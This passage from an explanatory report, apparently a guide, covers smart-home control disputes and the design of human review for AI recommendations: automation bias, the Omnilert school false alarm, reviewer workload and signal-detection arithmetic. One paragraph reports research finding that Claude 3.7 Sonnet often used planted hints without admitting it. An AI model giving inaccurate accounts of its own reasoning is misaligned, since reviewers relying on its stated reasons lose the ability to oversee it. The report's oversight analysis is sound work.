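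Some of these approvals may also have been sensible. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they might well have found helpful. Nothing real was at stake, so people might be more careful with their own front door. But the "never" rules stopped all 31 unrequested actions they covered, so that setting is a good choice for anything a household is sure it doesn't want.

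Prompts also need to describe the result of an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with users' files, found that approval prompts often showed a technical command rather than what it would do. A home system should ask "Unlock the front door for five minutes? Nobody is home" rather than show a device code and the word "approve", so that the resident can judge the request.

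### When a company takes over the thermostat

On 30 August 2022, as temperatures in Colorado reached about 90°F (32°C), the utility Xcel Energy locked thousands of customers' smart thermostats. The customers had joined a programme that let Xcel adjust their air conditioning to reduce demand on the grid. They got a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year, and could normally override the changes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). But the programme allowed Xcel to remove the override in an "energy emergency".

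Xcel told the television station Denver7 that the lock affected 22,000 customers for hours. One man's thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some people reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. The lock was the first since the programme began six years earlier, according to WPXI, so many customers had probably forgotten it was possible.

Xcel had a case for locking the thermostats, because customers are most likely to override the changes on the hottest days, when the grid most needs the savings. The customers had also agreed to the lock. But only one person in a household needs to sign up, and an elderly parent who lives there may not know about it. A utility could let people override the changes if they give up part of their payment. If one in ten did so, the utility would still keep roughly nine-tenths of the savings. A utility that insists on a lock should at least set a maximum indoor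 temperature and exempt homes where heat could make someone ill.

### When the cloud goes down

Residents can also lose control of their homes without anyone intending it. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which runs servers for many other companies, disrupted home devices. Users reported that Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025).

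During an AWS outage, some owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled beds woke up too hot or could not lower a raised bed. MacTrast's *AWS Outage Caused $2,000 Smart Beds to Overheat and Get Stuck* (2025) explains that the beds kept their last active setting. One owner, whose bed was stuck nine degrees above room temperature, said the company had confirmed it had no offline mode yet. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that another owner unplugged the bed. Service returned by 6 p.m. Eastern time, about 15 hours after the trouble began.

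When a device loses its connection, keeping the last setting is a reasonable fallback for a lamp but a poor one for anything that heats. A heater should return to a safe temperature by itself and have a button or dial that works without the internet. Unplugging a device works only if it has a plug that the resident can reach.

Running the assistant at home, as Trail does, avoids this failure and keeps recordings in the house. But a local hub can break too. Before relying on a device, a household could turn off the internet for an evening, then the hub, and see whether everyone can still get in, keep warm and switch on a light.

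### Partners, guests and tenants

Whoever installs a system usually controls the main account, and so has power over everyone else in the home. In 2018, the *New York Times* interviewed more than 30 people, including victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers and shelter workers, about abusers who used home devices to watch and frighten their partners. One woman said the code on her front door changed every day. The interviews show that such abuse can easily be mistaken for a faulty device, but not how common it is.

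Some AI safety tests now include the abuse of smart home controls. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) includes scenarios in which someone harasses a former partner through access they have kept, and a landlord uses smart controls to pressure a tenant for rent. An assistant will often be unable to detect such abuse, because a command to turn off the bedroom heating looks the same whoever is in the bedroom.

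Protection therefore has to come mainly from how the system shares control. Each adult should have their own account and be able to see who else has access. Everyone should be able to work the lights, heating and locks by hand and switch off any camera or microphone in their own room.

A shared activity log is harder to get right, because it can reveal that someone has been changing the heating remotely but can also show a controlling partner exactly when the other came home. A log of changes to settings and permissions would expose most tampering without recording everyone's movements. Someone who suspects abuse should speak to a specialist service before removing the abuser's access, if they safely can, because the abuser may notice and retaliate.

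Guests need to know where any cameras are and how to use the lights and heating without an account. Airbnb has banned indoor cameras in its listings since 2024, a rule that is easier to check than a promise that a camera is off.

A rented home is the tenant's for as long as they rent it, so the landlord should hand over the main account for devices inside the home at the start of the tenancy and keep no remote access. Tenants should also be able to refuse to use an app. In 2019, tenants in Manhattan whose landlord had fitted a smart lock to their building won a settlement that required him to give them physical keys. When someone moves out, whoever stays should delete that person's accounts and change the codes.

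### Robots with a remote operator

A home robot may let a stranger see inside the house and handle things there. The company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for chores such as folding laundry. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, its owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely, according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*. The Robot Report says that owners can set zones NEO will never enter and that NEO can blur people's faces.

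It is unclear how much the household robot NEO can do alone. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help. Contrary Research's *1X* says that the first consumer deployments have begun, so independent tests in homes may soon make this clearer.

The remote operator can control the robot's movements, so they are closer to a remote driver than to the Waymo agents who give advice. 1X says operators need the owner's approval, according to *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* from the news aggregator Particle.news. But the owner can't consent for a guest or a carer. A light on the robot should show everyone in the room when a person is operating it, and any of them should be able to end the session.

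People also want to know what a robot is about to do. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, and to tell them where it was going. They were happier for it to offer help unprompted when their hands were full.

A two-legged robot may fall if someone cuts its power, and one that freezes while holding a hot pan is still dangerous. The stop command should therefore make a robot put down what it is carrying and settle into a stable position, much as a driverless car should reach a minimal risk condition.

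### What the law requires of the product

Most smart home appliances will probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, so residents depend more on product-security law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. Among other things, manufacturers must:

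- sell the product with secure default settings, and protect it against unauthorised access
- provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years
- keep essential functions available after a security incident
- let users permanently delete their data and settings

The Act treats smart locks, security cameras, baby monitors and home voice assistants as "important" products. Their makers must follow recognised European standards or have an outside body assess the product.

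Britain's rules are narrower but have applied since April 2024. They ban default passwords that are shared between devices or easy to guess. They also require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how long they will provide updates, so a buyer can avoid a lock that will lose support in two years.

These laws protect households mainly against outsiders who break into their devices, and much less against a former partner who still has the password or a utility whose contract allows it to lock the thermostat. The right to delete data and settings helps people who move into a home with devices already installed, because they can reset each one and set it up under their own account. If a landlord or seller refuses to release a device, the safest course is to disconnect it and fit an ordinary lock or thermostat.

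## Setting up the review of an AI recommendation on a major decision

A resident who distrusts an automated heater can unplug it, but other people depend on the official who reviews their case. They include someone whose housing benefit is about to stop because a computer recommended it, a teenager whom a camera system has mistaken for a gunman, and a neighbourhood whose library a ranking tool has put first on a closure list.

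An organisation setting up such a review has to decide who does it, what they see and when, how long they get, and what happens to their verdict. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, lists about 40 features a good review could have. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, though it is not a formal test of legal compliance.

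### Choosing a reviewer who can disagree

The reviewer has to know the subject well enough to decide the case without the system. For a housing benefit, that means knowing the eligibility rules and what evidence claimants can realistically produce. The EDPS suggests listing the skills each role needs and periodically testing how reviewers decide without the system.

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced. An office should give these reviews to its senior caseworkers, but still expect wrong recommendations to mislead them fairly often.

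Reviewers also need the power to change whatever is likely to be wrong. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI systems exercise authority before anyone makes a final decision, because they turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. For example, a council that uses a ranking of libraries by cost per visit to choose which branch to close has already assumed that visits measure a library's worth and that a branch should close. An official who may only approve the top-ranked branch for closure or replace it with the second can't question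 either assumption. The review should go to elected councillors, or to a panel that can decide to keep every branch open.

### Finding evidence that does not come from the score

Suppose a tool recommends stopping a claimant's benefit because it counts the 600 euros she receives in her bank account each month as wages. The money is actually her flatmate's half of the rent. A reviewer who sees only the tool's score and the bank data will find that they agree. To discover the mistake, the reviewer needs to see a tenancy agreement, check with the supposed employer, or call the claimant.

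The office should therefore ask the claimant for an explanation before the review, and put the answer in the file. That adds perhaps two weeks, during which the benefit continues.

A person reviewing a gun alert has only a minute or two. Independent evidence might be a live view from another camera, or a call to a staff member who can see the student. Looking again at the same still image is a much weaker check, since whatever made the object resemble a gun to the software may also fool a person. A councillor could spend an afternoon at the library, because loan records don't count the people who come in to read the paper or keep warm.

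The EDPS also recommends hiding sensitive data that the review doesn't need. A reviewer rarely needs to know a claimant's ethnicity, but if the screen hides her disability, the reviewer may not understand why she missed an appointment.

### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who sees "stop payment" before reading the file tends to look for reasons to stop the payment. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a remedy called cognitive forcing, in which the screen is designed to make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

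These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But they liked the most effective designs least, and mainly those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited. Choosing ingredients also differs greatly from deciding whether someone can pay the rent, so the experiment supports the general idea more than any particular screen design.

For a benefit withdrawal, having the reviewer judge the case before seeing the AI's recommendation seems the right default. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests this for tasks that are not urgent. It takes longer because the reviewer has to read every file properly, and she may cling to her first answer when the tool is right. An office that doesn't have time to do this for every case could do it for all refusals and cuts and for a random sample of the rest.

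Judging first also leaves a more useful record. An external audit found that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the officers had recorded their own ratings first, the auditors could have seen how often officers changed them after seeing VioGén's, and checked whether those changes were right.

The method fits a gun alert badly, because the reviewer looks at the picture only after the alert. The software could at least show the question "What is he holding?" before it displays the word "gun" or a confidence rating. This would add a few seconds, and a school system should test whether it helps before relying on it.

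### What explanations and confidence scores can do

An explanation of a score usually lists the inputs that affected it most. If "income from employment" heads the list for the claimant with the flatmate, the reviewer knows which fact to check. The list can't include facts the system never received, such as a stay in hospital. The EDPS warns that explanations tend to describe a system's routine behaviour, so they may give little information about the unusual cases where a reviewer is most useful.

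Experiments on whether explanations help people review AI recommendations have had mixed results. In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance on AI when the task was hard and the explanation simple.

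The results are compatible if explanations help only when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes, where anyone can check a highlighted route by following it with a finger. A list of a patient's symptoms doesn't allow such a check, however sensible it looks. An explanation for a benefits reviewer should therefore cite a document she can open, such as the bank statement with the disputed payment.

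Confidence scores can help an office decide which files to spend more time on, but they help less with the decision itself. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, people appropriately relied on an AI more when its confidence score was higher, but the decisions they made with it did not become more accurate.

The EDPS's checklist includes showing confidence scores on the screen. Before displaying them, the office should test whether they can be read as probabilities by looking up past cases that the tool rated at 90% and checking whether it was right in about 90 of every 100, both overall and for particular groups of claimants.

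A false alarm at a Maryland school shows how misleading a confidence rating can be. In October 2025, the AI gun detector Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old student holding a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. The alert carried a 90% confidence rating, according to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The local news outlet The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts sent since 2023 had required a call to the police. Other alerts may have had lower ratings, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but there was good reason to doubt that a 90% rating meant a 90% chance of a gun.

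People disagree about what triggered the alert. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the state's inspector general for education cited the position and angle of the student's hand.

### When the recommendation is fluent text

A language model can write a recommendation that reads like a colleague's memo. The sentence "The claimant failed to disclose income from employment" combines a fact (money arrived), an inference (it was wages) and an accusation (she hid it). Because it reads smoothly, a reviewer may accept all three without checking the file. Given only a score, the reviewer would at least have gone to the file to find out what it meant.

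The length of an explanation can also mislead reviewers. In a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and longer explanations made them more confident without improving the answers. They judged accuracy better when the wording reflected the model's actual level of certainty. An office could ask its supplier for wording like this and test it in the same way as a confidence score.

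The reasons an AI gives for a recommendation may not be the ones that produced it. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used hints slipped into questions to reach its answers, but mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but a reviewer should still check the model's stated reasons rather than treat them as a record of what the system did.

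The office can require the summary to have separate fields for facts, rules and the recommendation, with a link from each fact to the page it came from. These links help a reviewer catch an invented payment, but not an omission, such as a doctor's letter the summary leaves out. For a decision to withdraw a benefit, the reviewer should therefore read the main documents before the summary.

She should also write down her own reasons before opening the model's draft. If she edits the draft instead, the file will contain a well-argued decision, but nobody will be able to tell how much of the argument was hers.

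### Working out how much time a file needs

A reviewer with 120 cases in a seven-hour shift has 3.5 minutes for each. If a file takes ten minutes to check properly, she can check only 42, or 37 if breaks and queries take up 45 minutes. Checking all 120 would take 20 hours, or nearly three reviewers working full shifts without breaks.

Mixing easy and difficult files helps less than managers might hope. If 36 of the 120 files need ten minutes each, they take six hours, which leaves one hour for the other 84, or about 43 seconds each. That may be enough time to confirm a routine award, but it is too little for a decision to take away somebody's income.

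Reviewers who lack the time to check everything have to choose what to check. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops recorded how people felt about these approaches, but not how many errors each one caught. Selective checking may suit decisions to award benefits, but in decisions to withdraw them, claimants whose files nobody opened would bear the risk of an uncaught mistake.

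The EDPS asks organisations to set a maximum workload for each shift, to keep reviewers free of other tasks during reviews, and to require breaks for those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. It doesn't suggest a figure for the maximum workload, but an office could find one by asking experienced staff to review 50 real files without hurrying, then basing the limit on the slower times rather than the average.

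### Adding a second reviewer

In its checklist, the EDPS also asks for more than one person to independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. The EDPS distinguishes two kinds of double review. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, each person judges the file without knowing what the other decided.

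Suppose each reviewer working alone misses one wrong withdrawal in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But suppose the second reviewer sees that a respected colleague has approved the withdrawal, and half the time just agrees. The pair will then miss about one in eight, so the second reviewer adds much less protection. The first reviewer may also be less careful, knowing that someone else will check.

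Even a parallel review is rarely fully independent. Two people who see the same score and the same incomplete file can easily make the same mistake, so it helps if at least one of them judges the case before seeing the recommendation.

A sequential review is still useful because the second reviewer can test the first one's reasoning, which is hard to do with only a verdict. The office can get some of the benefits of both sequential and independent review by having the second reviewer record a verdict before reading the first one's reasons.

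Reviewers who work independently will sometimes disagree, and the EDPS wants a documented way to break the tie, with senior management as a last resort. The rule should also cover what happens until the tie is broken. Payments should continue while a decision about someone's benefit is unresolved. When reviewers disagree about a possible gunman, waiting is dangerous, so the tie-breaker has to be someone who can look at the live camera immediately.

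### Protecting overrides and recording reasons

Advisers in the Polish job centres described earlier overrode the algorithm in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The way the offices worked seems to explain this low rate, which might be acceptable if the tool were extremely accurate. The EDPS says that advisers had no clear guidelines on when or how to override, and that the screen made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. The managers who discouraged overrides feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

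Telling advisers to be braver would not have removed that fear. The higher authority would have had to tell managers that it expected some overrides, and that an office with none would have to explain why. It should not set a target number, or advisers will override good decisions to reach it. Reviewers may also side with their employer without being told to, as professionals tended to do in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre.

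The EDPS's checklist asks employers to put the power to override in the written description of the job and to record every override for analysis. For any decision that harms someone, the reviewer should write a few lines whether she overrides or agrees, so that agreeing is not the easier option. The record could contain:

- her first verdict, if she judged before seeing the recommendation
- the documents she opened and anyone she contacted
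- the fact that decided the case, and where it came from
- her final decision, and why it changed if it did

Reviewers should give reasons that a colleague or a judge can check, such as "Payslips for March to May show earnings above the limit". "Agree with system" should not count as a reason.

### Making sure the verdict reaches everyone who acts on it

At Kenwood High School, the reviewers got the decision right. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline for the evening of 20 October:

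| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

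Police drew their guns on Taki Allen and three friends, who were waiting for a lift after football practice, then handcuffed and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* seems to place the cancellation after the search, but the school system, Omnilert and the students' complaint place it before, which left about 17 minutes to stop the police response.

According to The Banner's account of the inspector general's report, the alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. She didn't notice the separate text cancelling the alert until after police told her they had cleared the school grounds. The school system said it had trained its administrators in person, but could not produce attendance records.

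The superintendent had said that a person has to verify a threat before police can respond, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. That was true of the official route, but the principal's phone call was another route to a police response, and it had no step for checking whether the reviewers had already decided.

The four students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students allege in their complaint that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of Allen, and that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

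Omnilert says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This requires the cancellation to change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the old link sees "Cancelled at 7:06" across the picture. Similarly, the inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing. He also asked the school system to review how many people receive alerts. Those outside the safety team got them only "for awareness purposes", so they could have received each alert after it was reviewed.

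A principal must still be able to call the police about something she has seen herself. The dispatcher could ask whether the caller has seen the weapon or only the AI's picture of it. If the caller has seen only the picture, the dispatcher could check with the safety team while the officers are on their way.

The reviewer should also be told what happened after the verdict. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between 159 university students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their corrections changed anything. New features improved parts of the job by letting them filter which conversations to review and share with one another. They still doubted that their work mattered, and had some reason to, since the lecturer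 used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a missing link between the overseer's work and the system's behaviour. The study is small and doesn't measure errors, but the remedy takes little effort. A benefits office, for example, can send each reviewer a monthly note on the cases she overrode, including those she got wrong.

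### Opening an appeal

Some bad decisions will pass even a careful review, and the affected person is often the first to know. The explanation they receive should therefore state facts they can dispute. A claimant who is told "Your risk score was 0.83" has nothing to dispute, but if she is told "We counted 600 euros a month from J. Novak as wages", she can reply that J. Novak is her flatmate.

The person who hears the appeal should be new to the case and should read the claimant's evidence before the original verdict, for the same reason a second reviewer should. The benefit should normally continue until the appeal is decided. If it is worth 150 euros a week and the appeal takes eight weeks, the office risks losing 1,200 euros, but if payments stop, the claimant could lose her home because of someone else's mistake.

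A system can make many errors and still draw few appeals, because people give up, miss deadlines or assume that the computer must be right. In Poland, Panoptykon criticised the lack of any appeal against an assigned category. An office should therefore contact a sample of people who lost a benefit and did not appeal.

Appeals against a library closure have to be heard before the library closes. The council can publish the ranking and the data behind it, hear from users before the vote, and keep the building for a year in case the figures prove wrong. Nobody can appeal against an armed police response while it is happening, but afterwards the school and the police can give a prompt and honest account of it, offer support, and correct any record that describes the student as a suspect. Allen is now in therapy, according to The Banner.

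### Keeping the review in working order

The EDPS's checklist also recommends training reviewers before they start work, using cases the system is known to have got wrong. This is more useful than a general warning about automation bias, and the EDPS cites research in which people who had encountered failures in training became less prone to the bias. Top management should be trained too. Whenever the supplier updates the system, the organisation should reassess the whole review, because reviewers may have learned to look for errors that the new version no longer makes.

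Reviewers should also be able to "stop the line", a term from car factories where any worker can halt production after spotting a fault. If a reviewer finds in one morning that the tool has counted four claimants' rent contributions as wages, the EDPS wants her to be able to pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. The office has to decide beforehand what claimants receive during a pause and who may restart the system after an investigation.

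The EDPS suggests regularly inserting test errors to keep reviewers alert. Airports do this with software that adds fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefits office could plant a made-up file with a wrong income figure, and record whether the reviewer notices and how long it takes. The payment system must recognise such files and block them. The EDPS accepts these tests only where they harm nobody, which rules out inserting fake gunmen into a system that can summon real police. Staff can practise those cases offline.

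Finally, someone should read a sample of the logs, including cases in which the recommendation favoured the claimant. The EDPS gives 10% as an example, but a sample of that size is far more likely to include common problems than rare ones. If five files in 1,000 contain the same fault, a random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. The office can improve its chances of finding such faults by sampling more heavily where the tool's confidence was low or the stakes were high, while still choosing some files at random to catch problems that nobody suspected.

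Careful review can make a bad system look manageable. The EDPS considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm unfit for use, and says it should stay out of production until its designers have dealt with the risks. If reviewers overturn 24 of 120 recommended withdrawals in a day, the tool has wrongly recommended cutting off 24 people, and tired reviewers will miss others. The checklist doesn't define "frequent", so an office should set a limit on overturned recommendations during a trial in which the recommendations have no effect. Cases that the tool refers to a person because its confidence is low should not count towards the limit, since the tool is meant to refer them.

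Gun detection is a difficult case for this rule. Omnilert says it deliberately sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. On that view, constant cancellations are expected. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false alarms a day. Over a 180-day school year, that would be more than 2,000 cancellations that have to reach everyone who might call the police. A school system that accepts so many false alarms needs a cancellation process that works every time, which Baltimore County did not have in October 2025.

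## Measuring whether human review improves decisions

A benefits office can follow every step of a good review procedure and still make worse decisions than its software would have made alone. To find out whether review improves its decisions, the office has to compare three results on the same cases: what caseworkers decide without the software, what the software recommends, and what caseworkers decide after seeing the recommendation.

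Suppose the office takes 1,000 old files whose right answers it now knows. Caseworkers alone get 900 right, the tool alone gets 980 right, and caseworkers who review the tool's recommendations get 941 right. Human review of the tool's recommendations therefore produces 41 more correct decisions than caseworkers working without the tool, but 39 fewer than following the tool every time. The office can discover the second difference only if it also scores the tool alone.

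### How a reviewer can add errors

Psychologists analyse this kind of work with signal detection theory. Gaube and colleagues apply it to oversight, describing an overseer who gathers cues until they justify intervening. A hit is an override of a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm is an override of a correct one. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct ones.

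In the example, 20 of the tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer catches half of them (H = 50%), which leaves 10 errors. She overrides only 5% of the 980 correct recommendations (F = 5%), but this adds 49 errors, so the total rises from 20 to 59.

Two things determine H and F. One is sensitivity, or how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

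The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. In this model, every file leaves the reviewer with some doubt, and wrong recommendations leave more on average. d′ is the difference between the average doubt for wrong recommendations and for correct ones, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and the one in the example has a d′ of 1.64.

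The other is her threshold, the amount of doubt she needs before she overrides. A higher threshold reduces both false alarms and hits.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | Errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | – | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The reviewer in the example | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| The same reviewer with a higher threshold | 18% | 0.5% | 1.64 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
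| A more sensitive reviewer | 50% | 0.5% | 2.58 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Telling the reviewer to override less often reduces the total to 21 errors, which is still no better than the 20 without review. Even with the best possible threshold, she would override roughly two files in 1,000 and cut the errors only to about 19.5. To do much better she needs a higher d′, which has to come from better evidence, such as a tenancy agreement that the tool never saw.

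### When review breaks even

If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, a reviewer removes H·p errors per file and adds F·(1 − p). Review therefore reduces errors only if:

H·p > F·(1 − p)

With p at 2% and H at 50%, F must stay below about 1% for review to reduce errors. If the supplier improves the tool until only 0.2% of its recommendations are wrong, F must stay below about 0.1%. A software update can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful even if she works exactly as before. With a poorer tool, a reviewer can help despite a higher F. If H is 50% and F is 5%, she reduces errors whenever the tool is wrong more than about 9% of the time.

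The left side of the condition is the share of files where the reviewer correctly overrides the system, and the right side is the share where she wrongly overrides it, so review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct. An office can check this without finding the errors she missed. The rule assumes a choice between two options, such as stopping or continuing a payment. With more options, an override can replace one wrong answer with another.

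The mammogram experiment described earlier shows how hard the condition is to meet. At the error rates measured there, the most experienced radiologists would improve on a tool only if it was wrong in more than 28% of cases, and the least experienced only if it was wrong in more than half. This calculation treats all wrong classifications as equally serious, but in cancer screening some are more serious than others.

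Costs can be added to both sides:

H·p × cost of an uncaught error > F·(1 − p) × cost of a wrong override

Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to stop a benefit, and that wrongly stopping one does 2,000 euros of harm while wrongly continuing one costs 200 euros. The reviewer who raised the number of errors to 59 now prevents 20,000 euros of harm and causes 9,800. If each file takes ten minutes of staff time at 30 euros an hour, the review costs another 5,000 euros, which still leaves a net benefit of 5,200 euros.

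If the tool recommends awarding benefits instead, reviewers with the same error rates prevent 2,000 euros of harm and cause 98,000, because each wrong override now takes money from someone entitled to it. An office should therefore measure refusals and awards separately. It also has to decide how bad an eviction is compared with an overpayment. It should publish the figures it uses, since they can reverse the result.

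### What experiments on people and AI have found

In the largest synthesis so far, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the average person with AI at about the 70th percentile of people without it. But people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

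The second figure is less certain because only 54 experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the same three researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when they analyzed 106 experiments from almost entirely different studies, mostly with older kinds of AI. In that analysis, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

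The 2024 result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

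A tool's better average performance is not enough reason to remove reviewers. Most of these experiments count every error equally, but an office may employ a reviewer mainly to stop the few errors that would ruin somebody. People may also do better with independent evidence than with only the information the AI used. But the common assumption that people compensate for a tool's weakness in unfamiliar cases also needs testing. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did not outperform the AI alone on three tasks, even with examples unlike its training data.

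Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person check all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments. For example, a benefits office could have an AI tool check the arithmetic while a caseworker finds out where an applicant's money came from.

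Wrong advice from AI can worsen the decisions of people trained to check it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had received 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received deliberately wrong advice in three cases and scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether using ChatGPT improved diagnosis.

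Making corrections laborious seems to increase automation bias. In a 2025 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. This supports the earlier advice that overriding a suggestion should not take more work than accepting it. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

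In Yan's experiment on permission prompts, people who judged every action blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, while those who had set rules first blocked 33%. To know whether either kind of supervision helped, one would also need to know how often people blocked actions they wanted.

### Whether oversight prevents discrimination

Human review can fail in ways other than automation bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

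The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. These people became the job and loan applicants. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant had added well or repaid generously. Some professionals had no AI, while others had either a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

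The warning made no apparent difference. Participants followed the generic tool as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The fair tool removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while participants using the generic tool discriminated against women instead. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

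Yet even when a tool clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, a pattern Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned more by always following either tool, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. The researchers did not test the tools on a separate set of applicants, so the tools' advantage may be overstated.

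Participants in the experiment earned money for picking strong performers, not for being fair, so those who followed the generic tool may have been responding to that incentive. This makes the experiment a reasonable model of many workplaces. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An employer who wants reviewers to correct discrimination has to tell them so and measure whether they correct it.

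The participants' preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing overrides for bias. A benefits office could check whether its caseworkers override the AI to help claimants of one nationality more often than equally deserving claimants of another.

### Why Amsterdam stopped Smart Check

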